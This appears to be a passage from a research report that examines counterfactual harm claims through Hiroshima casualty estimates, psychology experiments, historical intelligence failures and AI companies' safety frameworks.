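Rufus Miles, a former senior civil servant, published the first full attack on the figure in 1985, calling the half million a "strange myth". He judged that the bombs had prevented at most about 20,000 American deaths, and possibly none. A year later the historian Barton Bernstein published the Joint War Plans Committee's table, which estimated 40,000 dead for the main plan, and concluded that the half million had "no basis in fact". In a passage that Emery and Pluff quote, he wrote that no American planner in 1945 would have put the number over 200,000. He still called the claim a myth in *Reconsidering Truman's Claim of 'Half a Million American Lives'* (Bernstein, 1999).

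The committee's table is strong evidence because planners drew it up to answer the president's question, before there was a bombing to defend. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a higher projection, which disproves the claim that there was none. In April 1945 the Joint Chiefs' planners projected 1,202,005 casualties for the two landings, including 314,619 killed and missing, and more if either campaign lasted beyond 90 days. (Such an exact total suggests that somebody multiplied loss rates by troop numbers.) Stimson's "over a million casualties" therefore matches a wartime projection, though nobody has shown that his informant had it in mind. In June the committee's estimate for the same two landings was less than a sixth as large. Both estimates came from the Joint Chiefs' own planners, so defenders of the bombing can accurately quote the April figure and critics the June one.

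The military historian D. M. Giangreco did the most to bring the high wartime figures to light. His 1997 article showed that they had circulated among officials. In 2003 he showed that one had reached Truman, in a memorandum from Herbert Hoover warning that 500,000 to a million Americans could die in the war. Bernstein had maintained that there was no proof Truman ever saw it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited*. Giangreco found the proof in the Truman Library. His article for History News Network, *President Truman and the Atom Bomb Decision*, recounts that Truman wrote "From Herbert Hoover" across the top of the memorandum and sent it to Fred Vinson, who managed the country's manpower. Truman then asked Stimson, Acting Secretary of State Joseph Grew and former Secretary of State Cordell Hull for written comments. American Heritage's *Did Truman Need to Drop the Bomb?*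 reports that Robert Ferrell, who edited Truman's private papers, concluded that the president "was exercised about the half-million figure".

That settles whether Truman saw the number, but it is harder to tell whether he or his advisers believed it. Giangreco stresses that Vinson, Grew and Hull did not dispute it. But Hoover wrote the memorandum to argue for offering Japan terms, and Hull spent his reply condemning the "appeasement proposal", so their silence on the figure may not mean they accepted it. The Army's staff did examine the figure, and found it "entirely too high under the present plan of campaign". Giangreco says they were objecting to Hoover's upper figure of a million dead, which by his account was double the Army's own estimate. In their reply to Stimson, however, they named the 500,000.

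Giangreco has stronger evidence in the Army's preparations. Under Roosevelt, the Army had sharply increased draft calls to supply 140,000 replacements a month for the war against Japan alone. In the worst year of the war, when it was also fighting Germany, it had lost an average of 65,000 men a month killed, wounded and missing. Replacements also fill the places of men who fall sick or go home, so the 140,000 isn't a casualty forecast, but the Army wouldn't have trained men on that scale if it had expected few casualties. The figure is good evidence because the people who set it had to act on it and had no reason to impress a later reader.

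Secrecy explains some of the gaps in the documents. The government kept its codebreaking secret for almost twenty years after the war, so Truman and Stimson could not have told the public how intercepted messages had revealed the build-up on Kyushu. This partly answers the critics' complaint that the high figures came with no evidence, but it doesn't explain why the memoirs use the word "lives" where the letter used "casualties".

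Few informed people on either side now deny that Truman feared heavy losses, that he had read Hoover's figure, or that some wartime projections passed a million casualties. No one has produced a wartime document in which Marshall predicts half a million deaths. Truman certainly saw that number from Hoover, and Marshall had agreed with his staff that it was too high. Ten years later, Truman attributed it to Marshall, which gave it Marshall's authority. He may have misremembered, but the memoir's figure was still inflated, and so was Bush's. Stimson's was about five times the committee's June estimate for the main plan, but it was in line with the April projection and implied fewer deaths than Hoover's warning.

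### Was invasion the alternative?

Every figure in the table is based on the assumption that the invasion would have gone ahead without the bombs. Stimson was more careful about this than the people who quoted him. His figure of a million applied "if we should be forced to carry this plan to its conclusion", which he expected to mean fighting until at least late 1946. He also wrote that blockade and bombing might make Japan surrender before any landing.

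A fair estimate has to allow for that chance. Let *p* be the probability that the landings would have gone ahead, *D* the American deaths if they did, and *B* the American deaths in a longer blockade and bombing campaign if they did not. Then:

expected American deaths without the bombs = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *B*

If *D* is the committee's 40,000, *B* is 5,000, and the landings had an even chance of happening (*p* = 0.5), the estimate is 22,500. The postwar figures are based on a *p* of 1, which gives the full 40,000, or 500,000 if *D* is half a million. The 5,000 and the even chance are made up for illustration, but setting *p* at 1 is also a guess, and an extreme one.

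The build-up on Kyushu affects both *D* and *p*. More Japanese troops meant more American deaths in a landing, as supporters of the high figures rightly point out. But news of the build-up also made the landing less likely, because the Joint Chiefs were about to discuss moving it elsewhere. If the build-up doubled *D* to 80,000 and halved *p* to one in four, the expected deaths would be 23,750, almost the same as before. Anyone who uses the intercepts to raise the estimated deaths from an invasion, but still treats the invasion as certain, is using only the part of the evidence that supports a high figure.

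A new landing site would probably have meant delay, possibly until the spring of 1946. The CIA study points out that this would have differed little from choosing blockade and bombing, since American forces would have continued both while they waited. King and General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, had wanted that strategy all along. Arnold predicted that the infantry could "walk ashore on Japan with their rifles slung". Fewer Americans would have died this way, but very many Japanese would have. The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 March killed 83,793 people, and Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that two more such nights would have exceeded the toll of both atomic bombs. Two such nights would have killed about 168,000 people, and estimates for the two bombs range from about 110,000 to 210,000, so the comparison is fair but not certain.

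The Soviet Union had promised to join the war and did so on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. It would have attacked even without the bombs, so the attack belongs in the baseline. In June the Joint Chiefs had told Truman that Russian entry "may well be the decisive action" in forcing a surrender, either at that time or shortly after an American landing. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, working in Japanese, American and Soviet archives, concluded that Hiroshima and the Soviet attack together brought about the surrender. Truman dismissed the Russian contribution entirely in his letter to Cate. The two shocks came so close together that nobody can measure their effects separately, but any figure for lives saved that assumes the bombs alone caused the surrender also includes the Soviet contribution.

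The United States could also have changed its terms. On 2 July Stimson drafted an offer that would have let Japan keep its emperor, in the hope of avoiding an invasion, but the Allies' Potsdam Declaration was much less explicit. After Hiroshima, Japan's civilian leaders wanted only that concession. Even then, the generals also demanded that there be no Allied occupation and that Japan disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. Truman would have struggled to win support at home for giving Japan what he had refused Germany. An earlier promise about the emperor might have brought a surrender sooner, and critics of the bombings often treat it as the great missed chance, but the generals' demands make that far from certain.

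All the lives-saved figures rest on a choice between the bomb and the invasion, which took shape mostly in hindsight. Nobody in Washington in 1945 had compared these options and chosen the bomb. Following the historian Alex Wellerstein, Emery and Pluff describe a plan to bomb, blockade and invade, and to have the Soviet Union invade as well. Marshall's staff were studying how to use atomic bombs to support the landings, and expected to have at least seven by the end of October.

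### The dead in the rest of Asia

Truman in his letter and Stimson in his article estimated American losses and mentioned that the enemy would lose at least as many. Neither gave a figure for deaths among people living under Japanese occupation, for whom each extra month of war was deadly whether or not the Americans invaded Kyushu.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Japanese empire caused some 17 million deaths from 1931 to 1945, an average of about 100,000 a month. Pike, a historian who defends the bombings, gives 25 to 35 million dead for the whole war in Asia and the Pacific from 1937, including about 5 million combatants, which works out at roughly 200,000 to 300,000 civilian deaths a month. Neither average is the rate for the summer of 1945, and much of the toll came from famine and disease, which do not stop when a country surrenders. Pike also cites orders found after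 the war that seem to confirm a general policy of killing Allied prisoners and internees, some 130,000 people, if the Allies invaded.

Even so, three more months of war at these rates would have meant roughly 300,000 to 900,000 deaths. The low end is several times the committee's 40,000 American dead, and the high end approaches Churchill's million. If the bombs shortened the war by three months, the best defence of them may be that they prevented these deaths, an argument their defenders in the 1940s hardly made. The argument also applies to other ways of ending the war sooner. If an offer about the emperor in June would have worked, failing to make it led to deaths at the same monthly rate.

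### Surrender by Christmas?

Truman ordered the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to study the effects of air attack on Japan, and it reported in July 1946. After interviewing surviving leaders in Japan, its staff concluded that the country would "certainly" have surrendered before 31 December 1945, and "in all probability" before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan to invade. If so, *p* was close to zero. Critics of the bombings have quoted the passage ever since. A reviewer of the historian Herbert Feis's account of the decision wrote in The New York Review of Books that most experts by then accepted the survey's view, and that Feis did not dissent from it.

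The survey's conclusion is also a counterfactual and deserves the same suspicion as Stimson's. A body set up to measure air attack found that conventional bombing, with the blockade, would have been enough, at a time when the Army Air Forces were campaigning to become a separate service, which they became in 1947. The earlier of its two dates for Japan's surrender, 1 November, was the day the Americans had planned to land on Kyushu, so if the survey was right, the invasion had never been necessary. Neither fact proves bias. But "certainly" is a strong word for a counterfactual claim, and the events of August count against it. After two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, Japan's ruling council was still deadlocked. The emperor had to break the tie, and army officers then tried to stop the broadcast of his decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the survey's conclusions contrary to the overwhelming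 weight of evidence. Bernstein, himself a critic of the half-million figure, also judged the survey's dates unreliable in a 1995 article.

Even if the survey was right, the war would have lasted eleven more weeks, from the actual surrender on 15 August to 1 November. At 100,000 to 300,000 deaths a month, about 250,000 to 770,000 more people would have died, most of them Chinese and other Asians, not counting the Japanese whom continued bombing would have killed. The survey's claim removes most of the American lives from the defenders' total, but it doesn't show that the bombs saved nobody.

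### Errors to look for elsewhere

Both sides made mistakes that could appear in any argument about harm avoided. Most are easy to spot by comparing the claim with its source.

- **Casualties become deaths.** Defenders did this in 1955, and The Wilson Quarterly did it again when it reasoned from casualty rates to "hundreds of thousands of Americans would die". Critics do it too. Kuznick's list of growing estimates puts Stimson's million casualties above Truman's half million lives, although the million means fewer than half as many deaths.
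- **A part stands in for the whole.** Emery and Pluff contrast Truman's half million dead with an estimate of under 31,000 casualties. The smaller figure covered only the first 30 days on Kyushu.
- **An old estimate passes for a current one.** The same article dates the committee's table to 15 July, a month late, which makes it look like the advice Truman had when the bomb was ready. An estimate needs a date, and so does the evidence behind it.
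- **The "if" drops out.** Stimson's million was the price of fighting to the very end. Later speakers made it the price of not dropping the bomb.
- **A number moves to a better witness.** It pays to ask who first gave the figure, and whether the person now credited with it ever agreed. Two witnesses may also turn out to be one, as when Truman's staff adjusted his letter to match Stimson's article.
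- **Silence counts as evidence.** Giangreco took the advisers' failure to dispute Hoover's figure as a kind of assent. On the other side, a historian wrote in The New York Times that no archival evidence showed "that such large numbers were conceivable", when planners had projected 1.2 million casualties in April 1945.
- **One alternative gets all the probability.** For defenders of the bombings it was a full invasion, and for the Bombing Survey an early surrender.
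- **Only some of the dead count.** Leaving out occupied Asia weakened the case for the bombs, and leaving out the Japanese strengthened it. Somebody who checks only for exaggeration will miss the first of these.
- **A bad figure becomes proof of a bad motive.** Some critics argue that because the later numbers were inflated, saving lives cannot have been the real reason for the bombings. But Truman's worry about casualties is all over the records of June 1945, when he had nothing yet to justify.

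## How well do people judge what would have happened, or what a rival will do?

Churchill thought the atomic bombs had saved a million American lives, and Rufus Miles thought 20,000 at most. Nobody can rerun 1945 without the bombs to see who was closer. Psychologists can test how people make such judgements, and in a few cases researchers have rerun simulated histories on a computer and scored people's answers. Claims about what a rival is doing are easier to check, but often only decades later, when archives open or someone counts the rival's missiles.

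### History that nearly went otherwise

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about claims that history had nearly taken another course. In the first of his two studies, experts tended to reject such a claim when it conflicted with the theory they used to explain the past. For example, a scholar who believes that nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers has a reason to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

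In his second study, Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and found the opposite reaction. They welcomed near misses, because a forecast that nearly came true hardly counts against the theory behind it. Someone who had expected hardliners to regain control of the Soviet Union could say that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Both reactions were stronger among experts who scored high on a measure of preference for simple, settled explanations.

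Either reaction can be reasonable. If a theory is good, many supposed near misses really were unlikely. Some failed forecasts also come close to being right, such as the prediction that Quebec would vote to leave Canada in 1995, when the referendum failed by little more than one percentage point. But the experts changed their standard of proof depending on whether the answer helped their theory, which is suspicious. Tetlock could not assign theories to people at random, so his results don't show how much of this was bias and how much was knowledge. Still, the two reactions together make a belief about a rival very hard to change. For example, an official who expected the rival to act, and saw it do nothing, can always say that it nearly did.

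Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow then tested whether experts could be persuaded to be less certain about the past. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reported that many could. When encouraged to think through particular what-ifs, experts were often surprised by how many other outcomes began to seem possible. But the more effort they put into exploring alternative histories, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many of them.

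Experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 100 per cent when the experts treated all the violent endings as a single possibility, but the total rose well above 100 when they judged six kinds of violent ending separately. To use invented numbers, an expert might give peace 80 per cent and violence 20. If asked separately about a clash at sea, an air strike, an invasion of Cuba, a Soviet move against Berlin, a limited nuclear exchange and an all-out one, the same expert might give each 8 per cent. The violent endings would then add up to 48 per cent, bringing the total to 128.

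At least one of those judgements must be too high, since only one ending can happen. Detail makes each story easier to imagine, and people forget to lower the probabilities of the others to match. When someone estimates the harm of holding back, a list of six ways a rival could abuse its lead will feel more alarming than the phrase "the rival might abuse its lead", even if the phrase already covers all six. A list of six ways a new system could go wrong will likewise make deploying it seem more dangerous.

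Forcing the numbers to add up to 100 removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show which of them to cut. Tetlock and Lebow recommended asking both why things turned out as they did and why they did not turn out otherwise, then going back and forth until the two sets of answers fit together. That is sensible advice, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Worse things people could have done

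Tetlock's experts had theories to protect, while other experiments have looked at how people protect their self-image. *Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six of these, with White participants, on how people use the bad things they did *not* do.

In one experiment, participants had to pick a criminal from a line-up. The evidence clearly pointed to a white suspect, and everybody accused him. For one group, the line-up also contained a black suspect who was plainly innocent. That group later felt more comfortable expressing less racially sensitive views. They seem to have treated passing up a chance to be racist as a credential, although everyone given that chance passed it up, so doing so was no evidence of their racial attitudes.

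A follow-up gave every participant exactly five such chances. When the researchers made some of them worry about seeming prejudiced, those participants remembered passing up nine on average, according to Medical Xpress' *Rewriting personal history by inventing racist roads not taken* (2012). In two other studies in the series, worried participants remembered people as having looked more stereotypically Black than they had. People who needed a worse alternative to compare themselves with exaggerated it in memory, without having to lie.

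Similarly, in related work, dieters who expected to eat freshly baked cookies exaggerated the unhealthiness of foods they had earlier declined. But thinking about worse alternatives licensed bad behaviour in fewer people than the headline results suggest. *The immoral road not taken* (Effron, 2011), the thesis from which this research grew, found the effect on hiring preferences among participants who already held relatively prejudiced attitudes. Thinking about unhealthy alternatives likewise made people eat more only if they usually did little to restrain their eating.

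The wider research on "moral licensing", in which a good deed seems to free people to do a bad one, also has a mixed record. Several large attempts to repeat its findings have failed. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the effect was clear when somebody else could see what participants chose. When nobody was watching, it disappeared once the analysis corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The finding may be more relevant to a company that defends a product in public, because others are watching it. But none of these experiments tested boards of directors, whose situation is very different from that of students with a line-up.

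One experiment comes much closer to the argument that "someone worse would have". After American soldiers abused prisoners in Iraq, Keith Markman and colleagues (2008) prompted Americans to imagine whether Saddam Hussein, the country's deposed ruler, would have treated the prisoners worse. Participants who did so felt less outraged about the abuse. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, use the experiment as an example of people excusing an act by comparing it with something worse. Saddam very probably would have treated the prisoners worse, but he was the wrong baseline. He had already lost power, so the prisoners would not have been in his hands if the soldiers had behaved decently.

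Effron, Epstude and Roese argue that counterfactuals suit motivated reasoning better than facts do, because people can imagine a counterfactual without having to check anything, and no later event can refute it. They say a person's preferences can influence which alternative they imagine, then whether they dwell on how close it came to happening or on how far it was from what happened, and finally how much weight they give it.

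In a 2022 study, Kai Epstude and colleagues asked Americans how the COVID-19 situation would have looked if Donald Trump had beaten Joe Biden in 2020. Republicans tended to agree that it would have been "a whole lot better", and Democrats that it would have been "a whole lot worse". At most one group was right, though both had lived through the same pandemic. The researchers could predict much of a person's answer from the party they voted for, before considering any evidence.

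The same research suggests that people can't settle such quarrels by agreeing on the counterfactual. Among participants who agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened under Biden, Trump's supporters blamed Biden for it more than Biden's supporters did. So two officials could accept the same estimate of what a rival would have done, but one could treat it as decisive and the other as irrelevant.

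Effron, Epstude and Roese suggest having people imagine both better and worse alternatives, and try different weights, before they reach a verdict. They did not test this possible remedy. They also leave open how motivation affects the belief that something would have happened anyway. "The rival will build it regardless" is a belief of this kind, and the experiments on imagining better or worse alternatives don't directly test it.

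### Running history again

All these experiments show what influences counterfactual judgements, but not how accurate the judgements are, since nobody knows the right answer. In 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced a programme to get round this problem.

When intelligence agencies review a failure, they usually conclude that different methods would have prevented it, and they turn these conclusions into rules for the future. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that hardly anyone had measured whether such conclusions were accurate, so there was little evidence that agencies were learning the right lessons. FOCUS was designed to test different methods of estimating what would have happened if someone had made a different choice at a given moment in the past.

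FOCUS used simulated worlds because real history can't be run twice. After a game ends, forecasters study the record. The organisers then ask the forecasters what would have happened if one player had acted differently at a certain point. They return to that point, change the action, let the game run on and compare the result with the forecasts. If the game involves chance, they can repeat the run many times to find out how often each outcome follows.

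Hundreds of people took part in IARPA's FOCUS programme. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who had helped lead the winning team in IARPA's earlier tournament on forecasting real events, entered a new team with Tetlock. She told Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that people usually learn from history "by intuition". IARPA now credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary of the programme contains no accuracy figures.

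Published results are limited. The most detailed are in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) on IARPA-funded work that closely matches the FOCUS design. Participants trained for an hour on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and a model of city traffic. They spent three more hours learning a structured method, then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions, six on each of three changes to a game. Members looked at past cases and the range of possible outcomes, drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast, then revised it after discussing their disagreements.

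Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three members' answers. The best method averaged each person's early and later forecasts, which improved the score by 0.0066 over a plain average. Giving more weight to members who had followed the method closely improved it by 0.0052. Giving more weight to members whose teammates had confidence in them worsened the score by 0.0034, and giving more weight to those who had judged the outcome of the actual game more accurately worsened it by 0.0019.

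This last result hints that people who are good at judging what happened aren't necessarily good at judging what would have happened, but the differences are tiny and the poster gives no margin of error, so chance could explain them. Comparing ways of averaging also doesn't show whether the teams were accurate. FOCUS therefore doesn't settle whether trained people make reliable counterfactual estimates.

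*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the same idea to AI forecasters, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. The forecasters received a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted its state at intervals up to turn 270. Lee and colleagues scored answers to yes-or-no questions by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

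Nine AI models had an average error score of 0.205 (lower is better) on questions 30 turns ahead. On questions 210 turns ahead they averaged 0.264, slightly worse than answering "50 per cent" every time. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the errors came from their forecasting. They were also overconfident. In a related analysis, a model estimated a level that a civilisation's treasury should have fallen below one time in ten. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

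Lee and colleagues also tested counterfactual forecasts. They copied a saved game, made one change, and let the altered game run. The change either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models did somewhat better when told about the change, with scores improving by between 0.013 and 0.062 on average. When similar wording described a change that altered nothing, their scores barely moved, so the wording alone doesn't explain the improvement. The models can apparently draw some correct conclusions about an altered world, at least in a game.

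Few people have taken the test so far. Ten volunteers answered 24 questions about the unaltered game, and their combined forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers. The sample is too small to show much about human ability, and Lee and colleagues treat this as a check that the test works on people at all. The models in the study, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also no longer the strongest.

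Even a much better score on Freeciv would not be enough to support the claim that a rival will act. The game's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, whereas a government or company may read the forecaster's press releases and change course because it expects an opponent to pause. The forecaster has to judge how it will respond.

### The German bomb

For real rivals, the only evidence is the historical record. Three cases are especially well documented, and they are famous because an estimate failed dramatically. Governments also make many correct estimates about each other, which get less attention, so these three failures can't be used to work out how often such estimates are wrong. They are useful for seeing how the errors arose and what governments did when they discovered them.

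The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. The fear that Germany would build one first was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists, and by the summer of 1940 it controlled uranium stocks in Belgium and the world's main source of heavy water in Norway. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

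The Germans were not ahead for long, if they ever were. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who decided to fund only modest work on a reactor. By the usual estimate, Germany spent about a thousandth as much as the United States. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which American scientists did in December 1942.

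The Americans knew none of this at the time. British intelligence officers had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, but General Groves wanted firmer proof. He sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head. In November 1944 Goudsmit went through papers that a leading German physicist had left in Strasbourg and found that the German work was still at an early stage. Other officers reasonably wondered whether the papers had been planted, but the laboratories and scientists that Alsos captured the following spring confirmed the finding.

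In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not need to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it. The project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave for that reason.

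The others had reasons to continue beyond the one that had brought them there. America was still at war with Japan, and the committee in charge of the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target as early as May 1943, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. By late 1944 the weapon was also nearly finished, and many of the scientists strongly wanted to see whether it worked.

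But the original counterfactual, in which only Hitler had the bomb, no longer justified the work. In 1942, even a small chance of that outcome was a good reason to start. By the end of 1944 that chance had almost disappeared, and continuing needed a separate case, such as saving lives in Japan. That case might have been sound, but no record suggests that the project's leaders made it before deciding to continue, and because the project had momentum, nobody required them to.

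### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had to guess how many intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, he would soon have. The joint estimates they wrote for the president fell as better evidence came in:

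| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 by about 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |
| Known since | 4 launchers in service in 1961, besides test pads |

The 1958 figures were estimates of what the Soviets could build if they tried hard, but in public debate people treated them as a forecast of what the Soviets would build. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted there was one, but could not reveal what he knew from secret flights over Soviet territory. Those flights had found no missile bases apart from test sites, though they had covered only part of the country.

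In the 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave the highest figure. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest, which was by far the closest to the truth but still more than ten times too high. It is hard to know how much credit they deserve, since a low figure also served their interests. An outsider in 1960 who noticed only that each service's figure suited its budget would have had good reason to distrust all of them and no way to tell which to believe.

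Photographs from the first spy satellites showed in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had fewer ICBMs than the United States, which already had several dozen. In October the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet forces. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 of the larger Titans.

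Robert McNamara, who had overseen most of the buildup as Secretary of Defense, acknowledged in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He still defended the original decision, because in 1961 he had not known what the Soviets would build in the coming years and had prepared for the worst. His argument has merit, since a count of existing missiles doesn't show how many will be built later. For the same reason, the discovery of September 1961 could never have stopped the programme by itself.

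McNamara also described how each side's precautions provoked the other's. By about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States. Historians still argue over how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one and how much would have happened anyway. If it was even partly a response, American fear of a missile gap helped produce Soviet missiles that did not exist in 1961. Nobody has managed to measure this acceleration effect here either.

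American forecasts meanwhile began to underestimate Soviet forces. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries had given from the early 1960s on. Most gave a range, and by his count even the high end exceeded what the Soviets later deployed in only nine of the 51. Analysts embarrassed by the missile gap may have become too wary of high forecasts, though the figures would look the same if the Soviet buildup had been surprisingly large.

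Wohlstetter's tally is better evidence than a single famous failure because he counted the hits along with the misses. It still covers only one rival and a few kinds of weapon over about a decade, and the forecasts overlapped, so one wrong idea about Soviet plans could make many of them wrong. But the misses do disprove the belief, which many people took from the missile gap, that governments always exaggerate their rivals' strength. They also helped persuade the government to let a group of outside critics, Team B, challenge the CIA's estimates in 1976.

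### The Soviet germ programme

In the third case, the rival was real and far more active than Western governments knew. In November 1969, President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. The treaty banned developing or keeping such weapons but had no inspection system.

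Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. From 1973 they built Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. Including the military's own laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, perhaps 60,000 at its height. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

The West had some warning. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but respected scientists disagreed with them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's decision, found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. He later led the team that disproved it by mapping where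 the victims had been and showing that those places were downwind of the plant.

Even the officials who suspected a violation had little idea of its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Before then, the West had no figure comparable to its missile estimates. A launch pad can be seen from space, but a fermenter for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccine, and both fit inside an ordinary building.

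In 1990 Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they did not want to wreck the other arms agreements they were negotiating with him. Inspectors visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The following year Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted to the programme and ordered it closed. A further agreement on visits broke down in the mid-1990s, and Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories. The United States did not resume making biological weapons.

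Anyone who said in 1972 that the Soviets would continue their germ programme whatever America did would have been right, and dismissing the claim as an excuse would have been a serious mistake. But it would not have justified an American programme, because a second arsenal would not have shrunk the Soviet one and would have created more laboratories from which anthrax could escape. The correct estimate did justify spending more on vaccines and detection, which the treaty allowed, and pushing much harder for inspections. Because Western governments underestimated the Soviets, they lost nearly two decades in which they could have pressed for both.

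The Soviet side made the opposite error. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had a secret programme and that the Soviet programme was keeping up with it. The United States may have encouraged this belief. In 2000 the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false stories about continued American work on biological weapons. The effect of these stories is uncertain, because the Soviet programme predated them and had other causes.

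In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured the American sites where he expected to find the rival programme. He saw old production buildings that had plainly stood unused for years, and concluded that the Americans had no programme. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report that they did, because that would give Moscow a reason to keep its own.

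## Where do AI companies and governments rely on the claim?

AI companies have made the claim publicly, and several have written it into their safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them. Readers can therefore check which parts of a counterfactual harm estimate each company provides.

### Two founding arguments

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to suggest a new AI laboratory. He had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

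Altman named Google as the rival and was nearly certain that somebody would develop AI. He didn't explain why Google would do it worse, or consider whether a second well-funded laboratory would make Google hurry.

OpenAI was more careful in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, which is unusually specific for this subject. The promise covers the case where the rival is no worse than OpenAI, though OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects qualify.

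Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Within six years, an argument for having someone other than Google at the frontier had led to two more companies trying to reach it. In the constitution it published in January 2026 for Claude, its AI model, Anthropic wrote that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier so that less careful ones don't have it to themselves. It called this a "calculated bet" but did not include a calculation. If powerful AI is coming regardless, this is a case of addition, so the bet succeeds only if Anthropic's presence makes other companies' systems safer or gets governments to regulate them better.

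### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy best shows how the claim can change a company's commitments, because Anthropic has published every version. In the first, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible.

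Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a much wider exception. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required the rival to be a rogue state or Anthropic's AI to help against it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eleven notable changes for version 2.0 but omits this one.

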